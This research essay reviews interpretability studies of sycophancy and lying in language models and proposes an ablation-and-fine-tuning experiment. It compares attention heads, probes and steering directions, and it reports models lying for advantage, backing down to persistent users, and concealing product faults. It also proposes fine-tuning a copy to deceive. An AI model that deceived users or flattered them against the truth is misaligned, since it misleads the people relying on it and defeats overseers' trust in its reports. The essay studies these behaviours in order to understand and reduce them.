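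In longer conversations, the results depended on the measure. Adding the sycophantic direction made the model give in to a persistent user 0.26 turns earlier on average, while adding the genuine direction changed this by only 0.02 turns. But the number of times the model changed its position rose by 0.14 with one direction and 0.10 with the other, so the two directions barely differed on that measure.

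### How far the two papers conflict

Pandey's sycophancy comparison is between all false claims and all true ones, whether or not the model agrees with them. Vennemeyer and colleagues compare agreement with false claims to everything else. Heads that detect false claims could produce the overlap Pandey found, and their signal could also help the model distinguish agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones. Both sets of results could therefore be right about the same model.

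The papers do not conflict over whether a single mechanism produces all sycophancy, because Pandey did not test praise or genuine agreement as separate behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not examine attention heads or lying, and they leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to dishonesty.

Comparing heads and comparing directions can also lead to different conclusions within one study. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave Gemma-2-9B three personas: one agreed with users out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. A classifier could tell the three apart perfectly from the activations at layer 14 onwards, but classifying them from the written replies was only 57.8% accurate. Yet the personas relied on largely the same attention heads. Of 96 ablated heads, 26 mattered more for warm agreement than for the other two kinds, and none mattered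 specifically for either of the others.

The instructions that set up the personas could explain some of the separation in the activations. A classifier was still 96.7% accurate without those instructions, when only the situation created the pressure, but the situations themselves then differed. The finding about heads is also limited, because ablating all the most important heads for warm agreement accounted for less than 5% of the layer's effect.

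Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, compared sycophancy with truthfulness and reached the opposite conclusion from Pandey. After a model answered correctly, they had the user say that the answer seemed wrong. The heads that best predicted whether the model would back down attended mainly to the user's expression of doubt. Steering these heads cut the rate of backing down from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B, and from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma-3-4B. The sycophancy directions in these heads had little in common with known directions for truthfulness, so the researchers concluded that the mechanisms are related but distinct.

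Pandey attributes this difference to the format of the prompts. The choice of comparison may matter more. Genadi and colleagues compared giving in with standing firm after the same challenge, while Pandey compared false claims with true ones, and a head that responds to a user's doubt may not respond to a false statement.

The same issue arises with probes. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on factual statements barely detected sycophantic lies, while Pandey's probes transferred from sycophancy to factual evaluation with a score of 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B, where 0.5 is chance. But Ying and colleagues tried to detect whether the model's answer had given in to the user, and Pandey tried to detect whether the claim in the prompt was wrong. Pandey's explanation for the different results is that a probe trained on the full residual stream also picks up features specific to one task, but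 Pandey's appendix describes the successful probe as trained on the residual stream too.

Training may also move the directions while leaving the heads in place. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Ying and colleagues' factual probes scored 0.74 at detecting sycophantic lies before chat training and 0.62 after it. They also found a general truth direction, so the different kinds of lie may still have something in common despite the poor transfer.

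### Lying, or obeying the word "lie"

Experiments on instructed lying have a further problem, because the model is also following an instruction. For example, *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) asked Llama-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true. On a set of scientific facts, the model answered 96.2% correctly with an honest prompt, but only 4.4% when the prompt described it as a lying AI. To score that low, it must have worked out most of the answers and then reversed them.

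The researchers copied activations from honest runs into lying runs and traced the effect to 46 heads in five neighbouring layers, less than 1% of the total. Patching these heads raised the lying model's accuracy on the scientific facts to 83.0%. It also helped on other subjects, though less, with accuracy reaching 40.2% for inventions and 46.0% for chemical elements. Probes trained on honest runs worked on lying runs in the early layers, but in later layers they often gave the opposite of the right answer. This suggests that the model first estimates whether a statement is true and then flips its answer.

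But one of the prompts that Campbell and colleagues used told the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones. A model can follow this labelling rule without trying to deceive anyone, so the 46 heads might produce lies or might carry out instructions to give the opposite answer.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, found a smaller lesion in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where ablating 12 of the 1,024 heads reduced instructed lying to about the rate at which the model gives wrong answers by accident. They also found that the model attends to words such as "lie" and "deceive" in the prompt in layers 11 and 12, and blocking this attention disrupts the lie. Some of the lesion's effect could therefore come from preventing the model from using the instruction to lie.

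Models lie much more when told to. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash lied 9.38% of the time when lying was useful but not instructed, and 87.50% of the time when it was instructed. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 53.12% and 85.94%. The instructed prompts also included a deceptive role and worked examples, so the instruction may not account for all of the difference.

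Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed and uninstructed deception inside Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some prompts told the model to deceive, and others only gave it a reason to. Probes trained on uninstructed deception classified 98.0% of the instructed cases correctly, while probes trained on instructed deception classified 89.3% of the uninstructed cases correctly. When the probes trained on instructed deception were also used to classify the type of deception, they correctly identified only 16.4% of uninstructed fabrications and 39.3% of uninstructed omissions. One would expect this if they had partly learned to detect the instruction.

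Steering transferred both ways. Adding the instructed direction for fabrication to prompts with no instruction raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100. Subtracting the corresponding uninstructed direction made 86.2% of the fabricated answers honest, compared with 35% for random directions. The two kinds of deception therefore seem to share something beyond obedience.

The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt. There, the instructed and uninstructed directions were almost at right angles, with cosine similarities of 0.05 and 0.01. Directions taken from the words of the answer were more alike, with similarities of 0.52 and 0.44, but steered less well. Someone who compared directions only at the end of the prompt would have concluded that the two kinds of deception were unrelated.

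Glover warns in *Caught and Corrected* that a direction found with instructed lies may represent compliance with the word "lie". Glover instead found an honesty direction using 48 scenarios that gave a model something to hide, such as a fault in a product it was selling, without instructing it to lie. Adding this direction to four models raised the share of honest answers from at most 7% to between 77% and 99%, even with a further instruction to conceal the problem.

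However, steering along this direction may push the model towards admitting bad news more than towards telling the truth. In one scenario, a battery lost about 40% of its capacity in six months. The steered model wrote that the battery "degrades completely" and could not be fixed, and the AI judge scored this answer as fully honest.

Wording can mislead in a similar way. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied models that denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Most of the lies were sentences such as "I do not know the answer", which an honest model would also say if it didn't know. Directions found by having a model play deceptive and honest characters seemed to detect these lies. But when the researchers compared only lies and honest denials with identical wording, the main directions did no better than random ones in Llama and Qwen, although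 one did better in Mistral.

### A cross between a flatterer and a liar

The first step would be to finish Pandey's experiment by silencing the 13 heads in Gemma-2-2B and measuring instructed lying, uninstructed deception and obedience to a harmless instruction, such as answering in the style of a pirate. If silencing the heads stopped instructed lying and the pirate style but not uninstructed deception, the heads would have more to do with obedience than with lying.

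The researcher could also ablate the heads that Huan and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and see whether the model still corrects its users.

Neither experiment needs a cross, which is more useful for fine-tuned models. A cross could use three copies of Gemma-2-2B:

- **P** has the 13 shared heads ablated.
- **S** has been fine-tuned to agree with users' false claims.
- **D** has been fine-tuned to deceive for its own advantage, with no instruction to lie and no user's belief to agree with.

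D is suitable only if it has also stopped correcting users' false claims, because the cross needs a behaviour that all three copies have lost. Combining each copy with an intact one must also restore normal correction. S or D may well fail this check if fine-tuning has added a push towards falsehood.

The researcher would then combine the copies in pairs that share a residual stream and measure how often each pair corrects a false claim. The shared heads might carry a single signal, that the claim is false. Or they might carry two signals along different directions, one that the claim is false and one that the model should be candid, and a correction would require both.

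| Copies combined | S and D lost the same signal in the shared heads | S and D lost different signals in the shared heads | S and D have damage only outside the shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and S | No correction | No correction | Correction returns |
| P and D | No correction | No correction | Correction returns |
| S and D | No correction | Correction returns | Returns if the damage is in different parts |

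Counting shared heads would miss the case in the middle column, which has the same pattern as the worm gene *lin-3* and its null allele.

Both crosses with P have a simple cis control, which moves the ablation to the fine-tuned copy. The cross between S and D has no control this simple, because adding two sets of weight changes together can overshoot.

The last column seems the most likely for S, because the shared heads changed little between the two Llama models while sycophancy fell sharply. If D gave the same result, and S and D still failed to complement each other, the researcher should look for common damage in later components, where the model may turn a recognised error into a correction.
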